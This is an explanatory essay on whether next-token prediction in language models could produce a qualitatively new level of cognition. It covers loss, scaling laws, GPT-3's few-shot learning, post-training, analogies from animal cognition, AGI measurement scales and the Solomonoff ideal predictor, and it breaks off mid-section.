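# Could a New Level of Machine Cognition Emerge from Next-Token Prediction, and How Would We Recognise It?

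## How next-token prediction works and where the question came from

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers start with random weights, run enormous quantities of existing text through the network, and adjust the weights so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody programs in grammar or arithmetic, yet models built this way turned out to be able to translate, do sums and write working code. Since about 2020 researchers have argued over whether the method leads only to an ever better imitation of text or at some point to a different kind of thinking, and over how anyone would tell.

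### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI paper, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its dataset of web text contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

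Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. A program generates everything a chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and running the model again.

Scoring the predictions takes one formula. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives the true tokens these (invented) probabilities:

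| Text so far | True next token | Probability p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(true token | preceding text)

N is the number of predictions, and the logarithm is natural. The three values average 2.84. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 17, which is the same as for a guess spread evenly over 17 tokens. If more training increases the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.08, the loss drops to 2.38 and the perplexity to about 11. A network that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257.

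No model can bring the loss to zero on ordinary text, because language itself is partly unpredictable. For example, "I really like" could just as well continue with "you" or "music".

Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives a token is the number of bits needed to encode that token for anyone who has the same model, so lowering the loss and compressing the text are the same task. This is why people loosely call language models "compressors". It is also why researchers report loss in either bits or natural-log units (nats), where one nat is about 1.44 bits. Scores from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

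### Pretraining and the scaling laws

Pretraining repeats this scoring procedure, adjusting the model's weights each time. The developers set the weights at random and feed in a passage. The model assigns a probability to each token based on the tokens before it, and the program computes the loss. The program then uses backpropagation, working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change to make the passage a little more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce four more, as if continuing an exam paper.

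Kaplan and colleagues trained many such networks, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or computing power. The usual form of such a scaling law is now

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

where C is computing power (or size, or data), L∞ is a floor, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out, though they expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. Later researchers added it for a better fit and, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) records, read it as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that no predictor can remove.

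The exponent is small, at about 0.05 for computing power according to Kaplan and colleagues. At that value, ten times the computing power reduces the loss above the floor by 11%, and halving that part of the loss takes about a million times the computing power. The formula summarises measurements, and no derivation guarantees that it holds outside the conditions measured. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope can differ between experimental regimes and treats the law as a local empirical model.

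The formula doesn't show which abilities a model has, because L is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens are easy to predict. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an online essay by Gwern Branwen, gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Gwern estimates that the losses of a model that picks "he" or "she" at random and one that always gets the pronoun right differ by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of who a pronoun refers to is a real ability, but it barely affects the average. The loss curve can therefore be perfectly smooth whether an ability develops gradually, appears suddenly or never appears.

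It is still hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss. When OpenAI published loss figures for its models in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

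### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Until 2020, researchers usually got useful work out of a pretrained model by fine-tuning it, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples of one task and adjusting the model's weights on them. OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning, but did them badly. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering.

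Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters and much the same design as GPT-2. They tested it without changing any weights. In the few-shot condition, they typically put 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then added a new English sentence and let the model continue. In the one-shot condition they gave a single example, and in the zero-shot condition only an instruction. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score beat the best fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word correctly after one definition.

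Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller models for comparison, starting at 125 million parameters. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores tended to widen with size, so larger models benefited more from the same examples. This observation started the argument, because nobody had written a procedure for learning from examples into the network, and the ability seemed to have come with scale.

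The GPT-3 paper's claims were more cautious than much of the later commentary on it. OpenAI's researchers looked for the effect because they thought it plausible that learning within the prompt would improve with model size, as other kinds of performance had. On most tasks they reported fairly smooth improvement with no sudden jump, and GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. They also left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining, which matters a great deal to any claim about a new kind of cognition.

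Gwern's essay draws the bolder conclusion. It describes the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a qualitative leap that the standard benchmarks largely missed. The strong form of its scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way left to lower the loss.

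The argument starts from rough estimates of how a model's loss, in bits per character, falls as it learns more about text. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers it to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to between 3 and 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People doing the same task reach perhaps 0.7. On this view, the gap between a good model and a person consists of everything simple statistics cannot capture, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether a character who died ten sentences ago can now speak, and what each guest at a dinner party is scheming. A model that predicted all of that as well as a person would have to understand it, or do something indistinguishable from understanding.

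That argument concerns a model with the lowest possible loss, and it does not show that training can produce one. Gwern conceded this and listed ways training might have failed. Learning what was necessary might have required more text than exists. The architecture might have been unable to learn abstractions at any size, or the network might have kept learning facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 counted as evidence against these failures because the loss had kept falling as predicted and new behaviour had appeared as it fell.

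Gwern wrote in the essay that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to about 1.73 for GPT-3, but the comparison appears to mix units. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the formula behind 1.73 seems to use natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. If anything, this makes the puzzle harder, because the same change in behaviour came with a smaller change in loss. In the essay's question-and-answer section, Gwern answered "Not that I know of" when asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that the change in behaviour would happen where it did.

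### What later training stages add

GPT-3 was a base model. The systems people use in 2026 start as base models and then go through post-training, which changes them enough to alter the question.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained briefly on long documents. These stages produced the base model and took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9 days and had three steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning on worked answers, which is still next-token prediction but on chosen text. The second was preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model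 generated its own answers and was rewarded for good ones, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

The product is a reasoning model, which writes a trace of intermediate steps before its final answer. The trace affects the answer because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and later steps can therefore use earlier results.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed how little human guidance this might take. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, with later updates), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on human examples of reasoning. Simple rules determined the reward by checking whether the answer matched or the code ran, and whether the output had the right format. The first version, R1-Zero, reasoned in text that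 was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for the full R1.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a longer training process for DeepSeek's later system. The laboratory pretrained its larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. It then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a separate specialist model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and trained a single model to reproduce their behaviour. OpenAI discloses less, but its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page also credits a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research.

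Such a system is still a next-token predictor in its mechanics. It outputs a distribution over tokens and writes one token after another, and most of its knowledge comes from pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

Reinforcement learning changes what a model's probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.3 for a token estimates how often that token would follow in text like the training text. Reinforcement learning shifts the probability towards a measure of how well the token helps the model reach a rewarded answer. A reasoning model may therefore give a high probability to a step that hardly any human author would have written.

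The name "next-token prediction" is now slightly inaccurate for pretraining, because many laboratories also train their models to predict several tokens ahead. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) explains that the widely used DeepSeek design still keeps the token-by-token chain intact.

### Three questions under one name

"Could next-token prediction lead to a new level of cognition?" can mean any of these:

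- Could pretraining alone do it, so that the new level would already be there in a base model?
- Could pretraining followed by reinforcement learning do it?
- Could any system do it whose output is a string of tokens, whatever its training?

People switch between these questions, often within one argument. Gwern's hypothesis was mainly about pretraining, and GPT-3's few-shot results are evidence about it. A proof found by a 2026 reasoning model is evidence about pretraining and reinforcement learning combined, so it cannot show by itself that pretraining would have been enough. A failure that researchers find in base models leaves open what reinforcement learning might add. The question about token output is the widest, and answering "no" would require an argument that writing one token at a time imposes a limit that no training can remove.

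*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compares open reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the recent progress among open models would remain even if their base models had not become better at prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

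The training stages are also becoming less distinct. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining data, so its base model had been trained on step-by-step reasoning before post-training began. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes midtraining stages in leading coding models that use hundreds of billions of tokens, much of that data being records of AI agents at work. It also found that measurements of the base model, including a form of the loss, did not reliably predict results after post-training. "Pretraining alone" described GPT-3 accurately, but whether it describes a 2026 base model may depend on what was in the training data.

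The question is current in December 2026 because the loss has started to fall quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, uses OpenAI's figures to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. The scaling law cannot be used to predict which abilities, if any, the next fall of that size would bring.

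## What would count as a new level of cognition

Gwern called the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 a qualitative leap, while Brown and colleagues reported fairly smooth improvement on most tasks. Both can be right, because people mean different things by a new level of cognition. Most claims rest on one of four criteria:

- A sharp break in performance: a modest increase in size, data or training takes a system from near failure to near success.
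- A new mechanism: the system represents or computes something internally in a way its predecessors did not.
- A new range of problems: the system solves problems that its predecessors could not have solved with any amount of time, practice or help.
- A new way of learning: the system picks up skills by a process its predecessors lacked.

Each criterion is a comparison, so anyone who claims a new level of cognition also has to name what they are comparing the model with. In AI research this is usually a smaller model of the same design, but it may also be an earlier generation of models, or people.

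The criteria also need different evidence. Test scores are enough to show a sharp break. Researchers have to look inside the system to show a new mechanism, or design an experiment in which the two mechanisms would produce different results. A new range of problems is the hardest to establish, because the claim that no amount of practice would be enough covers every possible attempt, and usually only a mathematical argument can support it.

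### Degree and kind in animal minds

Biologists and psychologists have had the same argument about humans since the nineteenth century. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin granted that the gap between the human mind and that of the highest animal is immense. He thought an ape could crack nuts with a stone but could not conceive of shaping the stone into a tool, or solve a mathematical problem. He still held that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", since other animals have memory, attention, curiosity and even reason, at least in early form. If abstraction or self-consciousness proved unique to humans, he thought they might be by-products of other advanced faculties, which came mainly from the long use of a highly developed language. Darwin's view therefore allows for abilities that only one species has, provided they grew out of shared ones.

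Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that there is a real discontinuity between human and animal minds. On their account, many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as two shapes looking alike, but only humans reason about relations between relations. A small child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although nests and doghouses look nothing alike.

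One objection is that animals pass tests of this ability. In one test, the animal sees a sample pair and must choose the pair with the same relation. After two identical objects (AA), it should choose BB rather than CD, and after two different ones (EF), it should choose GH rather than JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger arrays of objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could get the same score in a simpler way, by judging how varied each display is and choosing the one that is as varied as the sample.

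The two explanations make different predictions if variety is measured as entropy. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂ n bits, and a display of identical icons has zero. "Different" and "same" displays are therefore 4 bits apart with 16 icons, but only 1 bit apart with two. An animal that relies on variety should start to fail as the display shrinks, but only on "different" trials. In an experiment by Fagot and colleagues (2001), two baboons and two people learned the task with 16 icons. When the sample was cut to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons fell to chance on "different" trials but did as well as ever on "same" trials.

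This experiment was small, with only two baboons, but its design is a good example for studying machines. The baboons and the people both passed the original test, and the difference between their mechanisms appeared only when the experimenters changed something that affected one mechanism and not the other. A language model's high score on an analogy test likewise doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

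Not everyone accepted the larger conclusion. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that Penn and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. Another reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributed the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of all the closely related hominids that might have filled the gap. Language models have similar gaps. The GPT-3 series has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a steep rise in performance between those sizes could be a sudden jump or a gradual increase that nobody measured.

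Penn and colleagues' thesis, as worded, is also closer to Darwin's than the title suggests. They say that human and animal brains differ in the *degree* to which they approximate a physical symbol system, which manipulates structured symbols by rules. This difference of degree in how brains work would then produce a difference of kind in what they can do.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend that idea without proposing a special mechanism for relations. They argue that humans differ from other primates in how much information they can hold and pass between mental systems, and that this difference alone gives rise to new kinds of thought. Their clearest example is learning patterns such as *abbabbabb*, which a short program can generate by writing "abb" three times. A learner has found a pattern when it has a program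 shorter than the sequence. Using a simple model of rule learning, Cantlon and Piantadosi compared possible sequences with the shortest programs that generate them. Short sequences generally had no shorter program, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Patterns became detectable once the learner could use more than four or five items.

A learner with room for three items would therefore miss most patterns however long it practised. With more memory, the same learning procedure would find them, so the learner could solve a new range of problems without a new mechanism. The result is about an idealised learner, and their theory of human evolution is one of several. But the result undermines a common argument that a larger language model of the same design can only do more of what a smaller one already does.

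### Breaks without mechanisms, and mechanisms without breaks

In physics, an abrupt change does not always produce something new. Water's density drops sharply when it boils, but McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence*, a survey of the concept across the sciences, that liquid and gas do not differ in kind. An experimenter can turn one into the other without a jump by choosing the right path through temperature and pressure. Conversely, glasses and spin ices (a class of magnetic materials) take on new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool.

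Software has sharp breaks as well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a program that fails every test until a programmer adds the final control loop, and then passes. That loop need not be more remarkable than the rest of the code. A scoring rule can also produce a jump by itself, for instance by giving no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

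For a new mechanism without a break, the best-developed account comes from the evolution of nervous systems. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, define a major transition as a change in computational architecture: the basic operations, memory and routes for information out of which a brain can build its processes. They propose five architectures:

- decentralised, as in the nerve net of a hydra
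- centralised, as in a flatworm, where signals run mostly one way from the senses through a brain to the muscles
- recurrent, as in insects, where later stages feed back into earlier ones
- laminated, as in birds and mammals, where many recurrent systems work in parallel on the same information
- reflective, as in humans, where the brain can represent and alter its own flow of control

Barron and colleagues suggest that efficiency was the main cause of these changes. A recurrent network can run a signal through the same neurons several times, where a one-way network would need extra layers, which use more energy. The first animals with the new wiring may have done only what their ancestors did, using less energy. Later, the circulating signals provided a working memory, which let animals learn how events separated in time are related. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that this history is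 speculative, because brains do not fossilise, but it shows how a mechanism could change long before new abilities appear.

Another reason they don't define transitions by abilities is that lists of striking abilities tend to favour whatever makes humans special. Researchers also disagree about which abilities are basic and which derive from others.

If something similar happened in AI, a new level might first appear as the same benchmark scores achieved with fewer resources. Developers would notice the difference when they tried to build on it, for example if two base models had equal scores but one gained far more from the same post-training. Base-model measurements are already known to predict post-training results unreliably, but that could have many causes more ordinary than a hidden change of architecture.

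### Ways of learning and Pearl's ladder

The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted creatures by how they improve their behaviour. In the summary by Barron and colleagues, Darwinian creatures adapt only by natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by conditioning, repeating what brought a reward. Popperian creatures can try out an action in an internal model before risking it. Gregorian creatures also use language and what they learn from others. This scheme does separate creatures into kinds, and its criterion for a new kind is a new way of learning.

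Dennett's hierarchy fits language models awkwardly. They are first pretrained on language, which Dennett put at the top, and developers then add reinforcement learning, which resembles conditioning, two steps lower. A reasoning model that writes out an approach, finds a mistake and tries another before answering behaves something like a Popperian creature, though this does not establish that it has an internal model of what it is reasoning about. The order in which animals acquired these ways of learning is therefore a poor guide to what a machine will acquire next.

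A stricter hierarchy comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who set it out for general readers in *The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018). It has three rungs of causal reasoning:

- Association: how likely is recovery among patients who took the drug? In symbols, P(recovery | drug).
- Intervention: how likely is recovery if doctors give people the drug? This is P(recovery | do(drug)), where "do" means setting the drug from outside, whatever people would have chosen.
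- Counterfactuals: would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?

Data from one rung are not generally enough to answer questions on the next. Suppose that patients who take a drug recover more often. The drug may work, or it may be that only patients with milder cases take it, and records of who took it and who recovered may fit both explanations equally well. A randomised trial would settle that question but could leave a counterfactual question unanswered, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. If half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial gives the same numbers in both cases, but the patient would have died anyway in the first and lived in the second. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) proved more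 generally that, for almost all causal systems, complete data from a lower rung leave some questions on a higher rung undetermined.

This ranking of questions is the clearest example of a new range of problems, since no amount of lower-rung data can replace the missing assumptions. Using it to rank language models is harder, because text contains reports of experiments and much human reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A model may answer a counterfactual question correctly because it can work out the answer or because it absorbed the answer from its training text.

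### Emergence as a new description

Much of the AI literature uses "emergent" for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Krakauer and colleagues consider this too loose. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has become organised so that a few large-scale quantities are enough to predict what it will do. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from pressure and density, ignoring the positions of the molecules. Replacing fine detail with a few summary variables in this way is called coarse-graining, and it does not have to happen abruptly.

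For a language model, they want both successful performance and new coarse-grained representations inside the network. Performance alone is not enough because of how the model acquires it. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its simple atoms interact, and nobody designed it to do so. A language model, by contrast, takes in a huge amount of structured information, and training adjusts all its parts. It could in principle acquire each ability separately, in effect programmed by the text, with no simpler organisation underneath. An observer who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the model has such an organisation.

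This makes the criterion of a new mechanism testable. Researchers would have to find a small set of internal variables that predicts the model's behaviour on a task, show that the model uses them, and show that smaller models lack them. Krakauer and colleagues judged in 2025 that the existing evidence was provocative but incomplete. They also accept that all engineered software hides irrelevant detail in this way, so coarse-graining is necessary but not sufficient.

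Krakauer and colleagues then separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which is a more debatable step. A calculator has many capabilities but cannot turn one into another, whereas a physicist can carry the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. Intelligence in this sense is doing "more with less", with few concepts and little energy, and they saw no proof of it in language models. Under this definition, a machine that solved problems no person could solve would not count as intelligent if it relied on enormous computation and thousands of unrelated tricks. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but many people who ask about a new level of cognition would want to include such a machine.

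### Scales made for AI

Several groups have proposed scales for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. These scales are useful for tracking progress, but most divide a continuous quantity into steps.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, defines the most explicit levels. An "emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A second axis separates narrow systems from general ones. Because the levels are cutoffs on a percentile scale, a system that improves from the 89th percentile to the 91st goes up a level, while one that improves from the 51st to the 89th does not. Morris and colleagues deliberately rate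 what a system can do, not how it does it, so a new mechanism alone would not change a system's level. Only the top level allows for a difference in kind, since it could include tasks that no human can do.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. The total is continuous and can hide the arrival of a new level of cognition. For example, both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A model that began to retain what it learned from its conversations would have a new way of learning, but it would gain at most ten points, and steady improvement in several other areas could add as many.

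François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the objection that skill can be bought. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, a system can become excellent at chess and useless at everything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Very roughly,

intelligence ∝ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

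If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles, which a person can solve from a few examples, to try to measure this. The ratio of skill gained to experience needed is again continuous. Chollet also distinguishes between coping with new examples of a familiar task, unforeseen situations in a broad field, and entirely new tasks. These are closer to separate kinds of ability, although the distinction depends on how far a task is from anything the system has met before.

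The newest proposal, also from Google DeepMind, is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. A system takes unpublished tests for each faculty and receives a profile instead of a single score. According to *Gubernaut* (2026), which applies the scheme to a controller for AI agents, evaluators compare the profile with the distribution of human scores and make no assumption about mechanism. The scheme treats the faculties as different kinds of ability and does not rank them as levels, but a profile would at least show a jump in one faculty that an average would hide.

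### Whether the scaling hypothesis can be tested

Even if researchers agree on a criterion, a prediction that new abilities will appear may be too vague to test. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law as computing power grows. A plateau would refute it, but they find it uninteresting unless loss is connected to ability. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that no result could refute this, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model shows no new abilities, a supporter can still say that the next one will.

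The usual definition makes this worse by requiring an emergent ability to appear both sharply and unpredictably. An ability that somebody had correctly predicted would not qualify, so a successful prediction could never count in favour of the hypothesis.

They also doubt that anyone knows how to measure the abilities in question. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so psychologists take the tests to measure something in common. Language models' results do not show the same pattern, so the IQ of about 150 that journalists have reported for GPT-4 has no clear meaning. Researchers can design tests of whether apes understand other minds because they know that cooperation and competition made this ability useful, but nobody has a comparable account of what a language model's abilities are for.

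The best reply is to state the ability and the threshold beforehand. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend making exact predictions, using several scoring methods, and publicly registering the hypothesis and analysis before the experiment. For example, a researcher might predict that the first model to bring its loss on a given text below 1.5 will solve at least half of a specified set of a hundred unpublished problems, and that models with a loss above 1.6 will solve fewer than five, even with partial credit. If the first model below 1.5 solves only ten, the prediction has failed.

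This makes the hypothesis testable again, but supporters have to give up unpredictability as part of the definition. A failed prediction refutes only the claim about that ability at that threshold, so the general hypothesis would lose credibility only through a series of failures. But a single good case can confirm the claim that *some* new ability will appear, so it is important to decide whether the cases already on record are good ones.

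### Few-shot learning as a worked example

OpenAI's researchers partly predicted GPT-3's few-shot learning. They expected it to improve with model size, so a flat result would have counted against their prediction, but they did not name a threshold.

The evidence on sharpness is mixed. Improvement is generally smooth, and three-digit addition is the well-known exception. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for the model with about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last step is a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between, so the apparent break may not be sharp.

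Brown and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their internal processes, so the results cannot show a new mechanism. The design had hardly changed from GPT-2, so any new mechanism would have to be in the learned weights. Larger models in the series tended to benefit more from examples, which fits a mechanism that strengthens gradually at least as well as one that appears at a certain size.

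Few-shot learning mostly fails the test of solving a new range of problems. It removed the need for fine-tuning, which was an enormous practical change, but researchers could already fine-tune smaller models to translate or answer questions.

The strongest case for a new level of cognition is in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights lastingly, but what the model learns from a prompt is lost once the prompt is removed. This ability emerged gradually, since GPT-2 had already shown traces of it. It may also explain other abilities that seem new. Krakauer and colleagues report one possible explanation, that many "emergent" abilities come from a predictable improvement in using examples, combined with training in following instructions. If so, many of these abilities would reflect the same underlying change and shouldn't be counted separately.

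GPT-3 looks less impressive by Chollet's measure, because the denominator includes the roughly 300 billion tokens it had already trained on as well as the thirty examples.

Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns the task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. Recognition would be closer to looking something up than to learning. One test is to invent a rule that no training text contains, such as an arbitrary code that assigns nonsense words to combinations of shape and colour, and see whether accuracy on new combinations rises as the prompt includes more examples. If it does, the model cannot be recognising that particular rule. It could still be assembling the rule from familiar pieces, but people learn new rules that way too.

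## Arguments from theory about what prediction can teach a machine

Nobody had derived GPT-3's few-shot learning from theory before experiments showed it. Researchers have also tried to work out from the training method what a next-token predictor could learn. Some conclude that prediction can teach a machine more than the people who wrote its training text knew. Others conclude that it leaves a machine unable to plan, or to reason at length without making errors.

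### Whether human writing sets a ceiling

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that next-token prediction could take a model beyond the abilities of the people whose writing it learns from. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a model that learns only from human writing should at best match the people who wrote it. Sutskever replied that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that produced it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who write. A model that knew how people's characteristics affect what they do could also guess how an imaginary person of far greater ability would behave. Sutskever expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

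Whether a good predictor understands depends largely on what "understanding" means. In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Sutskever treated accurate prediction as the way to make understanding measurable. By that definition, any good predictor understands, but it remains unclear how well its predictions hold up for people and situations unlike any in its training text.

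Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. The model is given 8,633 first, so it has to find the factors to predict what comes next. With long primes, this is vastly harder than multiplying.

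Ordinary text often has the same asymmetry. Scientists can write a results section by running the experiment and noting what happened, but a predictor would have to work out the result in advance. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, gives an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors facing a new disease they don't understand write in their case notes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model can guess "fever" because coughs and fevers often go together, but to keep improving its predictions across many patients, it would need something like a theory of the disease.

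These examples show that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but they don't show that any model will surpass it. A model that cannot factor incurs a loss of about 3.3 bits on every digit of the first prime, so training favours learning to factor. But a network cannot learn this if factoring takes more computation than it can do. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't manage it for large primes.

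Yudkowsky also concludes that a system trained on such a different task would probably not think as humans do. If he is right, comparing a model's abilities with human abilities could be a poor way to recognise a new level of cognition.

### Compression and the ideal predictor

Since lowering the loss and compressing the text are the same task, one can also ask what a perfect compressor would have to know. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that the last small improvements require the most knowledge, and puts this as "The last bits are deepest". In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of English text, and from their guesses he estimated that English contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character. A statistical method based on short strings of characters later reached 1.46 bits, according to a passage that Gwern quotes. That is only about 0.2 bits worse than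 the upper estimate from people, who had used everything they knew about language and the world.

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every computer program that assigns probabilities to texts, gives a program of K bits a weight of 2^(−K), and averages their predictions using those weights. Shorter programs therefore count for more. Suppose that one program, K bits long, exactly describes the process that generates a text x, and gives the text probability P(x). The ideal predictor's own probability, M(x), includes that program's share, so

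M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) P(x)

and, taking logarithms,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K

The left side is the ideal predictor's total loss in bits, and −log₂ P(x) is the loss of someone who knew the process exactly. The difference is never more than K bits, however long the text. If K were a billion, the difference over ten trillion tokens would average at most 0.0001 bits per token.

This is the best mathematical support for the view that there is no limit to what prediction can teach a machine. If the process behind a text includes a physicist working out a result, the ideal predictor will in the long run predict about as well as if it could do the physics. But no computer can run this predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Gwern supported the scaling hypothesis but was uneasy about arguing from such ideals, and wrote that "It feels too much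 like a magic trick". Gwern noted that other methods also solve AI in theory but need computers bigger than the universe.

### What a finite network reaches

A real network has a fixed number of weights, sees a finite amount of text and learns by small adjustments. Solomonoff's theorem does not cover four factors that, according to the essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), affect what such a network learns from its data: its capacity, how well signals pass through it, how much useful signal the training procedure receives relative to noise, and how easy the loss is to optimise.

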